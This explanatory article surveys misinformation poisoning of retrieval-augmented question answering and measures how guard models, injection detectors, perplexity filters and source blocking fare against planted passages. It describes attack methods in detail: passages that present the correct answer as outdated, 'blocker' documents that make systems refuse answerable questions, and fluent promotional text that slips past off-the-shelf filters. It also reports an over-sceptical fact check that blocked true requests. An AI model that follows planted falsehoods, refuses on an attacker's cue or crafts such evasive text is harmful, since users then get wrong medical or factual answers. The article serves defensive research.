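# Safety filters and misinformation attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

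## What is a misinformation attack on retrieval-augmented question answering?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a system looks up text relevant to the question and passes both to a language model, which answers from that text. Without retrieval, the model has only its training data, which stops at a cutoff date and leaves out private material such as a company's own files. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the deployed examples.

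Anyone who can add text to the document collection has a chance of getting it retrieved and passed to the model. In a misinformation attack, someone plants false passages where the system will retrieve them, so that it gives an answer the attacker chose. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent. This definition suits the problem well because the planted text can look exactly like an honest mistake, even though the attacker is acting deliberately.

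That likeness is a problem for content-safety filters, which block text they class as harmful. A wrong date or dose in polite encyclopedia prose is neither violent nor abusive. Such a filter may lower the success of these attacks, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on which text it checks and at what step.

### From documents to answer

The system indexes its documents before anyone asks a question. It cuts them into passages, often of about 100 words, and a small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.

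Retrieval begins when a question Q arrives. The system encodes the question as well and scores every passage T against it:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same one), and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues use k = 5 by default, and other experiments use 10. The score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true.

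In the generation step, the system puts the k passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) summarises earlier findings that when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model often follows the passage, provided it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Operators want this behaviour when the documents are newer than the model, but misinformation attacks exploit it.

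### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the usual threat model, the attacker can only add or edit documents that the system may later retrieve. The attacker cannot alter the language model, the retriever or the user's question. Zou and colleagues also studied an attacker who can read but not change the parameters of a publicly available retriever.

An attacker can plant misinformation by editing Wikipedia, putting up a website that a crawler will collect, or, as an insider, adding a page to a company's knowledge base. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who may insert exactly one document of at most 100 words and knows only the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer to be promoted.

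In *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that change the answer to a known question from attacks that promote a claim, such as "product X is worth buying", across many future questions whose wording is not yet known. They consider the second kind the more realistic threat, but found few examples of it and almost no defences against it. Nearly all published success rates are therefore for attackers who knew the question in advance.

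In a hypothetical example, a user asks a health assistant whether a certain medicine is safe to take with grapefruit. The correct answer is no, because grapefruit interferes with how the body breaks the medicine down. The retriever returns five passages. Three are clean and contain warnings against the combination. An attacker planted the other two, which contain the false claim that the medicine is safe with grapefruit, written in the even tone of a patient leaflet. The attack succeeds if the assistant answers yes.

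### The two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The first, the retrieval condition, is that the passage must be among the top k retrieved for the target question, because the model receives only those passages. The passage must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer, which is the generation condition.

Their comparison attacks show what happens when one condition fails. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, they planted texts that only repeated the question. The retriever returned all of these texts, but the system gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time because the texts contained no false claim. Another method produced text that was optimised to steer the model but did not resemble the question. The retriever returned none of it, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time. Plain false passages,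 with no wording added to bring them closer to the question, succeeded 69% of the time, even though the retriever returned only about half of them.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured the two conditions separately. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions, one planted passage per question, k = 10, and GPT-5-mini as the model. When the planted passage was an ordinary false paragraph, the standard RAG system retrieved it for about 61.5% of questions and gave the attacker's answer to 52.1% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives about 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured over all questions. The difference presumably comes from questions where the model gave the attacker's answer without having seen the passage.

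Korn then promoted the same wrong answers with passages from a published attack, CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as out of date. The retriever returned these passages almost every time, and the success rate rose to 83.0%. By rough arithmetic, the ordinary paragraph would have reached only about 52% even if the retriever had always returned it. The rest of the gain came from how the passages framed the disagreement. Korn reached the same conclusion for three of the four system designs in the study.

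A language model that reads all its passages in one prompt does not simply adopt the answer that most of them support. In Korn's test, only one of the ten passages was planted, and Korn had kept only questions for which the clean top ten included a passage with the right answer. The attack still succeeded on more than four questions in five. The planted passages in the grapefruit case could therefore succeed even though the clean ones outnumber them three to two.

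### PoisonedRAG and the attack success rate

Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG as the first attack of this type on RAG, and most later work uses it as a baseline. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 produce a wrong answer for each question, and planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million clean passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, and without access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The headline figure of about 90% comes from these experiments.

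The measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. For M questions Q₁ to Q_M with chosen wrong answers R₁ to R_M,

attack success rate = (number of questions Qᵢ that the system answers with Rᵢ) / M

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared as a string anywhere in the response. They checked this measure against human judgement on Natural Questions and found modest differences. String matching gave a success rate of 97% for both GPT-4 and PaLM 2, while human judgement gave 92% for GPT-4 and 98% for PaLM 2. According to the thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the field has since converged on scoring each question against a preset wrong answer, though some authors refine the count. Korn, for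 example, excludes responses that also give the correct answer.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation. Five planted passages competed for five retrieval slots, and on Natural Questions they filled 96% of them, so for most questions the model read little or nothing except the attacker's text. Korn objects that such a test shows whether a model follows its context, but not how it weighs conflicting evidence. Zou and colleagues did vary the number of planted passages, and the attack succeeded more often as they took up more of the five slots. When they retrieved 50 passages instead of five, so that only about a tenth of the context was planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Also, without any attack, their default system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, so on the other 30% there was no correct answer for the attack to displace.

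An attack's success probably depends less on the size of the collection than on how many clean passages score well enough on the particular question to compete for the k slots. A collection can grow enormously without adding any such passages. The same thesis cites a reproduction in which success fell as the knowledge base grew from tens of documents to over a thousand, yet Zou and colleagues reached 94% to 100% success on 21 million Wikipedia passages.

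Newer models have weakened the attack but not ended it. In 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested single planted passages, using only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The one-passage form of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions with GPT-5.5, depending on the dataset. It succeeded more often with GPT-5.2 (40% to 66%) than with the older GPT-4o (25% to 44%), so resistance does not rise steadily with each release. CorruptRAG-AK, in which the planted passage describes the correct answer as outdated, succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions with GPT-5.5. A single success rate for "RAG poisoning" therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, the number of planted passages and their style.

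### False statements, hidden instructions and refusals

Attackers plant at least three sorts of text in RAG collections, and the literature does not keep the names apart.

A misinformation attack relies on planted passages that make false statements about the topic and are written for any reader, human or machine. PoisonedRAG and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both work this way. ToxicRAG uses a single passage that presents a false claim as an update to existing knowledge. In the grapefruit case, a pharmacist who came across the planted passages would see two leaflets with wrong information and no sign of a computer attack.

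Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection, are commands to the model planted in the retrieved text, such as to give a certain answer to a certain question. They work because models tend to follow instructions wherever these occur in the prompt. When Zou and colleagues tested this type of attack on Natural Questions, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 97% for their false statements. But in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, an instruction-style passage was the strongest attack on GPT-5.2, at 91% to 99%, and one of the weaker ones on Mistral-7B. The more important difference for a defender is that a command can be detected. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors found injected instructions with very few errors. The grapefruit passages contain no command for such a detector to find.

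Text that makes the model refuse is a denial-of-service attack. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can lead a RAG system to decline a question on the ground that it lacks information or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. The user with the grapefruit question would get a refusal instead of a warning. Users are unlikely to suspect an attack because models often decline questions. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, since the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse. Under the definition of attack success rate above, a refusal counts as a failed misinformation attack, even though the user doesn't get the correct answer.

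Attacks with the same aim can use different means. For example, one of the blocker designs uses an explicit instruction, while others do not. Researchers also define the terms differently. Shafran and colleagues treat all RAG poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues say that poisoning differs from prompt injection. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a filter "stops RAG poisoning" unless they know which sort of text the testers planted.

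### Where a filter can sit

Zhurekbay and colleagues assume a defender who can change the question, filter or rewrite the retrieved passages, adjust the prompt and process the finished answer. The defender cannot vouch for every document in the collection and does not know which passage, if any, is planted. If documents are also checked at ingestion, when they enter the collection, there are four places for a filter.

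| Position | What the filter reads | What it would read in the grapefruit case |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Each new document, before any question exists | Two leaflets among thousands of other documents |
| Question | The user's question | A polite question about a medicine and a fruit |
| Passage | Each retrieved passage, before the model reads it | Three warnings and two reassurances |
| Answer | The finished response | "Yes, this medicine is safe with grapefruit" |

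A filter at ingestion has the longest-lasting effect, because a document it rejects cannot affect any later question. But it has to screen each document before anyone knows which claim will matter. Xu and colleagues found that defences at this stage are sparse and that most research has gone into later stages, although a planted document does its most lasting harm by staying in the store.

A filter on the question can do very little against this attack, because the question comes from an honest user, its wording is harmless, and the attacker never changed it.

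A passage filter is best placed to detect the attack because it can take the question into account, and some designs also compare the passages with one another, which can reveal disagreement between warnings and reassurances. The filter can also let planted passages through or remove clean ones, and either error changes the mix of evidence that the model reads.

An output guard, which checks the finished answer, may receive only one short sentence. The same sentence would be true of many other medicines, so the guard cannot detect the error from the wording alone. It would need information about the drug's pharmacology, or at least the five passages used to generate the answer.

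## What do guard models check for, and does it include falsehood?

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its developers train or prompt it to judge text against a hazard taxonomy, which is a list of harms such as violence, hate and sexual content. Most of these lists include only a few kinds of falsehood, mainly false statements about people, elections and professional matters. Even for these, the guard can usually check a claim only against what it learned in training.

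### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard family is typical of guard models. The prompt format in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation contains a list of unsafe categories, a conversation between a user and an agent, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", list the violated categories on the second. The format has places for the user's and the agent's messages but none for a retrieved document, so an operator who wants to filter passages with Llama Guard has to present each one as if the user or the agent had written it.

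According to the *Llama Guard 3 8B* entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, an operator can use the probability that the model's first output word is "unsafe" as a score. The operator then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Some classifiers score each category separately. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built small guards with seven categories, each with its own threshold, so an operator can make the filter stricter on self-harm, for example, without changing the other categories.

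The better guards do this job well for the hazards on their lists. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts from nine risk categories, mixed with harmless ones. It scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B scored 91%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 73%, and the later Llama Guard 4 scored 67%. The guards did far worse when they had to quote the words that justified their verdict. The best at this task, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored only 12% on prompts. This matters for misinformation because anyone checking a claim must first find it in the text.

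Guards also differ in who writes the list. Llama Guard 3 comes with a predefined set of categories. A deployer can edit the list because it is in the prompt, and Cruz Filho and colleagues describe the taxonomy as swappable, but Meta trained the model on the original categories. Google's ShieldGemma instead takes a written policy and a text, and answers whether the text violates the policy. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) note in *AEGIS2.0* that ShieldGemma handles one policy at a time, so a deployer with several policies must run it once for each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also applies a policy that the deployer supplies. (The 20-billion-parameter "GPTSafeGuard" that Wu and colleagues tested, with an F1 of 87% on prompts, is probably this model.) With guards like these, a deployer worried about misinformation can write a policy against it.

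### Where the taxonomies mention falsehood

The most widely copied list of hazards comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate standard has twelve: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Llama Guard 3 adds elections and the abuse of code interpreters, for a total of fourteen. The Llama Guard 4 page hosted by NVIDIA lists the same categories. None is called misinformation, though three are close to it.

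Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Cruz Filho and colleagues, who map their own categories onto the standard, limit it to statements about a real, named person. The planted grapefruit leaflets are about a medicine, so they fall outside the category.

The specialised advice category covers medical, legal and financial matters, so a leaflet about a medicine falls within its subject matter, but the category does not depend on whether the advice is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AILuminate accepts such advice as long as the model adds a disclaimer. If a guard applied that rule literally, wrong advice would pass if it carried a disclaimer, while correct advice would violate the policy without one.

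The elections category is the closest to misinformation in the usual sense, and also the least settled. Cruz Filho and colleagues left elections and disinformation out of their classifier in August 2026 because they considered that part of the standard unstable. Modular's *8B Q6 K*, a vendor's summary of Llama Guard 3, lists elections and intellectual property among the categories that require up-to-date factual knowledge.

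Many false statements fit none of the three categories. For example, a wrong date for a treaty or a wrong author for a novel doesn't defame anyone, give advice or affect an election. The standard attack tests consist largely of short factual questions about details like these.

Aegis 2.0, a dataset and taxonomy from NVIDIA, does include misinformation. It has twelve core categories and nine finer ones, including "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy". Annotators could mark a text as "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, and Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into the nine finer categories. They call these categories sparse, so a guard that uses the dataset is trained on few examples of misinformation compared with violence or hate.

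How the annotators worked may matter more than the number of examples. Their instructions were to judge each text by intonation, context and the speaker's intent, and to notice whether it made them uncomfortable. They could look up unfamiliar words in a dictionary or on the internet, but the instructions included no step for checking whether a claim was true. A guard trained on such labels can learn the style in which misinformation is often written, such as that of a conspiracy theory, but the annotators would probably have labeled a false statement in the style of an encyclopedia "Safe".

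Other lists leave out falsehood. Gehrmann and colleagues report that ShieldGemma's standard policies cover sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and profanity. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from Singapore's government technology agency, has categories for hateful, sexual, self-harm, insulting and physically violent content, plus one for all other misconduct.

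These omissions are mostly deliberate. Gehrmann and colleagues note that practitioners commonly separate safety hazards, such as weapons or adult content, from quality hazards, such as unreliable answers. Under this division, a false statement about a harmless topic is a quality problem and outside a guard model's scope. The division works less well for retrieval-augmented systems, where an attacker can deliberately cause the quality problem.

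### Why a true and a false passage can get the same score

Suppose an operator puts a guard model in front of the grapefruit assistant as a passage filter. The guard reads the three clean warnings and the two planted reassurances one at a time and gives each passage x a score s(x). The filter removes every passage whose score reaches a threshold t. Two rates describe how well it works. Recall is the share of planted passages that it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean passages that it wrongly removes:

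recall(t) = P(s(x) ≥ t | x is planted)

false positive rate(t) = P(s(x) ≥ t | x is clean)

All five passages are about the same medicine and the same fruit. All five read like patient leaflets, and if the guard assigns them to any hazard category, it will be medical advice for all of them. Now suppose that the score depends only on topic, tone and category, and that these features have the same distribution among planted passages as among clean ones. Then the scores also have the same distribution in both groups, and

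recall(t) = false positive rate(t) for every t.

A threshold that removes 5% of the planted passages also removes 5% of the clean ones, and lowering it until the filter catches 80% of the planted passages also deletes 80% of the clean ones. The filter therefore works no better than removing passages at random. Flagging a passage also doesn't change the probability that it is planted. Two of the five grapefruit passages are planted, so each has a 40% chance of being planted, both before and after the filter flags it. Further training does not help as long as the guard uses the same features, because those features do not differ between planted and clean passages.

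The conclusion follows logically from the two assumptions, so the question is how often they hold. An attacker can partly control whether the second holds by copying the topic and tone of a genuine leaflet. There is some indirect evidence for the first, which concerns what guards respond to. Ghosh and colleagues found that training guards with a full definition of each hazard did not give consistently better results than training them with only the category names. They suspect that the underlying model already recognises a hazard from its topic and only has to learn the nuances that make a text on that topic harmful. They made this suggestion in passing, about ordinary hazards, and did not test it on false statements.

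The argument fails in two main cases. The first is false text that is obviously dangerous. If a planted passage recommended drinking bleach for an infection, a guard could flag it as harmful without evaluating any subtle medical claim, while a clean passage on treating infections would pass. The planted grapefruit leaflets are also dangerous, but only someone who knows how the body breaks down the medicine can tell.

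The second case is a guard that has learned the relevant fact. A large guard model, for example, was probably trained on text saying that grapefruit interferes with certain medicines. If its policy covers false claims, its score can then depend on truth as well as topic and tone, and recall can rise above the false positive rate. This is most likely to work for well-known, stable facts and least likely to work for recent events or a company's internal documents, which are the main reasons for using retrieval. A guard that relies on its training data also has trouble telling genuine updates from attacks that present the correct answer as outdated, because both contradict that data.

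A guard can also remove clean passages at a higher rate than planted ones, which could tilt the remaining evidence towards the attacker. This could happen with the grapefruit passages if the guard responds to alarming vocabulary, because the clean passages are warnings that may well mention overdose, organ damage or death, while the planted ones are reassuring.

### GlobalLies: 669,280 requests for misinformation

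Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, measured how often guard models flag misinformation when a user asks for it. They collected false claims that had circulated in eight regions in 2025, using local fact-checking organisations as sources, and rewrote each claim as a request to write an article. Replacing the country, city or person in each request with a blank produced 440 templates. They filled the blanks for 195 countries to create the GlobalLies dataset, which has 83,660 prompts in each of eight languages, or 669,280 in total. Two of the authors checked 50 randomly chosen prompts and agreed that only two could be read as true.

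The team ran three generations of Llama Guard on all the prompts. They also tested ShieldGemma-27B with an explicit policy against misinformation. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each guard labelled unsafe.

| Language | Llama Guard 1 (7B) | Llama Guard 2 (8B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | ShieldGemma (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2 | 6.1 | 42.6 | 6 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 5.0 | 46.7 | 4 |
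| French | 1.5 | 8.3 | 37.8 | 4 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 7.6 | 33.8 | 5 |
| Urdu | 0.7 | 10.2 | 50.3 | 3 |
| Farsi | 0.2 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 5 |
| Nepali | 0.2 | 4.0 | 42.2 | 2 |
| Igbo | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 0 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the increase in flagged prompts from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3 mainly to the new defamation category. That can hardly be the whole explanation if defamation means false statements about a named person. At most 93 of the 440 templates (about a fifth) have a blank for a political or public figure, but Llama Guard 3 flagged more than two fifths of the English prompts. Either the guard also applied the category to countries and groups, or other categories such as hate contributed. The results give only the share of prompts flagged, not the categories, so they don't show which explanation is right.

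Many of the prompts that passed show the gaps in the taxonomy. One was a request for an article about how the number of full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. Khan and colleagues observe that this claim about an economic trend fits neither the defamation category nor the elections category. They saw the same gap with false claims about public health, policies and institutions.

The third column doesn't show whether newer guards are learning to detect falsehood, because the team ran the guards only on requests for false articles and did not measure a false positive rate. The team also built a set of 400 requests based on true claims from the same fact-checking sources, but used it for a different defence. Running Llama Guard 3 on that set would have shown whether the guard responds to false claims or to controversial subjects. If it also flagged 40% of the true requests,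 its 42.6% in English would be an example of the equal-score problem.

Each of these prompts asks a model to write an article, often about a scandal, an outbreak or an outrageous remark, so the guard can respond to the request as well as to the claim. A planted passage makes no request and states its claim in neutral prose, often about a much duller subject. The rates in the table therefore don't measure how often guards catch retrieved passages. For Llama Guard 3, they more likely overstate that rate than understate it.

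The 400 true requests were used to test a retrieval-based fact check. A language model turned each request into a search query, a search service returned five documents, and the system dropped sources with a poor reputation. A model then classified the request as factual if the documents supported it and as non-factual if they contradicted it. Only requests classified as factual went to Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the articles. The check reduced false articles by up to 53%.

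The check also blocked many true requests. Llama-3.3-70B wrote an article for nearly every true request without the check, but for significantly fewer with it. Khan and colleagues call this over-scepticism, because the classifier tended to reject a claim when the five documents did not clearly confirm it. The classifier's instructions probably made this worse, since they allowed only two answers and neither was for missing evidence. Accuracy was often best when the search was in the language of the region concerned, but it stayed low in Igbo, which has little material on the web.

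Unlike the guards, this check has access to evidence about the claim itself, so the equal-score argument does not apply to it. But it depends on retrieved documents. In GlobalLies, those documents came from the open web and the user supplied the false claim. A misinformation attack puts the false claim in the documents, so a fact check that searched the same poisoned collection could find the planted passages and count them as support.

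### Does it help to add a category for falsehood?

The ShieldGemma column is a first test of this remedy. The policy prohibited demonstrably false claims, claims against the scientific consensus and conspiracy theories without evidence, yet ShieldGemma flagged at most 6% of the requests in any language. The wording of the test may partly explain this. The policy prohibits text that contains false claims, but ShieldGemma had to decide whether a user's question violated it, and a request for an article could be read literally as making no claim. The guard might do better on a passage that states the falsehood.

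Gehrmann and colleagues, at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested custom categories more systematically. Their data came from exercises in which staff tried to make retrieval-based question-answering systems misbehave. The systems drew their answers from news and company filings. The team's own taxonomy includes "counterfactual narrative", which means information based on an untrue premise, such as misinformation. They ran four guards with the developers' default prompts, then with prompts they had expanded to cover the new taxonomy. To measure false alarms, they used 649 ordinary business queries written by experts. The table shows the percentage of queries that each guard flagged.

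| Guard | Counterfactual queries, default prompt | Counterfactual queries, expanded prompt | Ordinary queries, default prompt | Ordinary queries, expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 4 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16 | 18 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| AEGIS | 13 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 5 | 26 | 0.0 | 32.8 |

With the expanded prompt, ShieldGemma caught the most counterfactual queries, but it flagged ordinary queries even more often, so it did slightly worse than blocking queries at random. By contrast, the AEGIS guard caught 21% of the counterfactual queries and flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary ones. It may have flagged them for reasons other than falsehood, because a flag for any reason counted as a catch. The counterfactual queries came from people who were trying to provoke a failure, so they probably differed from routine business questions in tone and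 subject. An attacker who plants a passage tries to remove such differences.

Llama Guard 3 caught only 5% of the defamatory queries with either prompt, even though its training included a defamation category. The team suspects that fine-tuning ties each guard to the taxonomy and definitions it was trained on, so new text in the prompt changes little.

Ghosh and colleagues report a more encouraging result. After training their guard, they gave it a new policy on medical advice that prohibits, among other things, false or misleading information about treatments, medications and health conditions. The guard reached an F1 of 0.90 on synthetic examples, and a version also trained on dialogues with rules about permitted topics reached 0.94. But the published examples of violations are easy to recognise. One tells readers to ignore the side effects of a diet pill because they are a myth spread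 by the pharmaceutical industry, and another suggests treating a broken leg at home with the help of a video. The planted grapefruit leaflets contain nothing like this. The policy also permits general information about medications, and a guard without knowledge of the interaction could easily classify both the warnings and the reassurances as such.

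## How many planted passages do existing filters catch?

Operators can already run many kinds of filter on retrieved text, from guard models to simple word statistics, and each kind checks for a different warning sign. In published tests, filters caught anywhere from almost all planted passages to none, depending mostly on whether the attacker's text contained the sign being checked for. Few of these tests used plain false statements, and the guard-model test closest to that case concerns product recommendations.

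### Guard models and injection detectors on product listings

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven attacks on a shopping assistant that retrieves product listings, reorders them by relevance and recommends three. In each attack, the attacker edits one product's listing to get that product recommended. IOA adds a command to the listing. CORE-reason, CORE-review and TAP use a language model to write promotional text and revise it according to how the assistant responds. STS, SRP and RAF use an algorithm to search for strings of tokens (words or word fragments) that move the product up the list.

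Yin and colleagues then ran three off-the-shelf filters on each product listing before and after the attack. Two of the filters, Llama-Guard-4-12B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, are guard models built to find harms such as violence and hate. The third, Prompt-Guard-2-86M, is a small prompt-injection detector. The team also trained its own version of Prompt Guard on examples of the attacks.

The table shows each filter's F1 in percent. A filter that flagged every listing in this evenly divided set would score 67%. The second column shows how often the attack worked without a filter, meaning that a product originally ranked tenth appeared among the three recommendations.

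| Attack | Success without a filter | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 54 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| CORE-review | 47 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| TAP | 40 | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| IOA | 15 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| RAF | 2 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| SRP | 1 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
| STS | 1 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

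Llama Guard scored between 11% and 26% on every attack except STS. Yin and colleagues also report what share of its alarms were false. From these two figures, we can estimate that it flagged about 8% of the clean listings but only about 6% of those attacked with either CORE method. This is close to what the equal-score argument predicts for a guard that responds to topic and tone. The attacked listings were the clean ones with promotional text added, so that text must have turned a few "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones.

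Qwen3Guard's scores imply that it flagged only about 1% of the clean listings, although Yin and colleagues conclude that both guard models flag them constantly. Their description fits Llama Guard. Outside TAP, Qwen3Guard flagged hardly any attacked listings either.

Prompt Guard raised no false alarms, but it did well only on IOA and STS, whose text contains what the team calls explicit injection-style markers. It caught almost none of the passages from the other attacks, including TAP, whose text can contain orders to the model. An injection detector may therefore miss even a command if the attacker phrases it as persuasion.

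The two attacks that Prompt Guard caught were among the weaker ones. STS almost never got its product recommended, and IOA did so about 15% of the time. The CORE attacks succeeded about half the time, and no off-the-shelf filter scored above 12% on them. The text of the CORE attacks reads like a buyer's guide or a customer review and contains no unsafe content or commands.

The further-trained version of Prompt Guard caught all seven attacks, with an average F1 of 96.9%. Yin and colleagues trained it on listings from only 104 search queries and tested it on other queries. When only about one listing in ten was an attack, its F1 fell to 81.2%, because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when attacks are rare. Because the training data included examples of every attack in the test, the result shows that a detector can learn the patterns of known attacks but gives little evidence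 of how it would handle a new one.

Attackers manipulate rankings and cause false answers in the same way, by adding text to a document that the model relies on. But a ranking usually has no single correct answer, and a listing can promote a product without false statements. Promotional text also has a recognisable tone that the planted grapefruit leaflets lack, so the trained detector would probably do worse on those leaflets than on product listings. The off-the-shelf filters' failure on the CORE attacks is more likely to apply to the leaflets, because both use fluent text with no commands in it.

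### Perplexity and fluent text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the passage one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage of n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Jumbled words score higher than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter removes passages above a chosen threshold. It works best against attacks like STS, where an algorithm picks the tokens and the result often reads like gibberish. RAF and SRP also use an algorithm, but theirs favours fluent text, which should make them harder to catch this way.

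Researchers usually report a perplexity filter's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 would be perfect and 0.5 is chance. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites values of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, both far worse than chance, from Zou and colleagues' tests of PoisonedRAG. A language model wrote the planted passages, so their wording is easy for another language model to predict. Clean passages contain more unusual names, lists and awkward sentences, so a perplexity filter would tend to remove them first.

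Mohanty and colleagues reproduced a defence that combines perplexity filtering with duplicate removal, and it had little effect on answers. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 77% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. Removing duplicates doesn't help because the language model writes each planted passage in different words.

An AUC of 0.12 means that perplexity can help identify planted passages. A filter that removed the most fluent passages instead would have an AUC of 0.88 on MS-MARCO and 0.75 on Natural Questions. But it would be detecting machine-written prose, so it would let through falsehoods written by people and remove accurate text produced with a language model.

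A test on web pages suggests that the reversed filter would also be weaker outside these datasets. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches to answer one question and write a report with citations. The attacker adds a short text to a page that the agents often retrieve, such as a Reddit thread, to promote an invented restaurant or product. The researchers inserted the text into the search results before the agent received them, so they did not alter any live page.

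Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 clean ones of similar length, and the poisoned snippets were again more fluent. A filter that removed fluent text would have had an AUC of 0.675 using perplexity, and 0.650 and 0.615 using two related measures. The signal was probably weaker here because each poisoned snippet still contained text from the original page. The paper also cites an estimate that about 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. As that share grows, fluency will become a less useful sign of an attack.

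### Blocking sources and checking finished reports

An operator can also filter pages by source rather than content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, on 176 questions. By design, this stops every attack hosted on those sites but none hosted elsewhere, and it also removes every honest post on them. The table shows the averages per question.

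| | No blocking | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Report quality (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent lost almost a fifth of its pages and did not search for replacements. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades the reports, although the quality score hardly changed. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the language model writes and does not capture what community posts contribute, such as first-hand experience. This is plausible for restaurant tips, but for the grapefruit question an operator might be willing to give up Reddit. The attacker could then put the leaflets on a website that looks like a pharmacy's, which the blocklist would not catch.

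Zhang and colleagues also considered having a language model screen each retrieved snippet for signs of manipulation. They did not test how many attacks this would catch, but they estimated that screening only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, depending on the agent, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%. They note that a smaller trained classifier would use less compute, but nobody has a labelled set of poisoned and honest posts to train it on, and attackers' methods would keep changing.

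Their last test looked at the finished report and removed no sources. For each successful attack, they compared the poisoned report with the one the agent had written for the same question without the attack. The similarity in meaning was between 0.86 and 0.89 for the three agents tested, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions within the same topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80. The attack typically changed only a small part of the text, so a filter that looked for unusual reports would not flag the poisoned ones.

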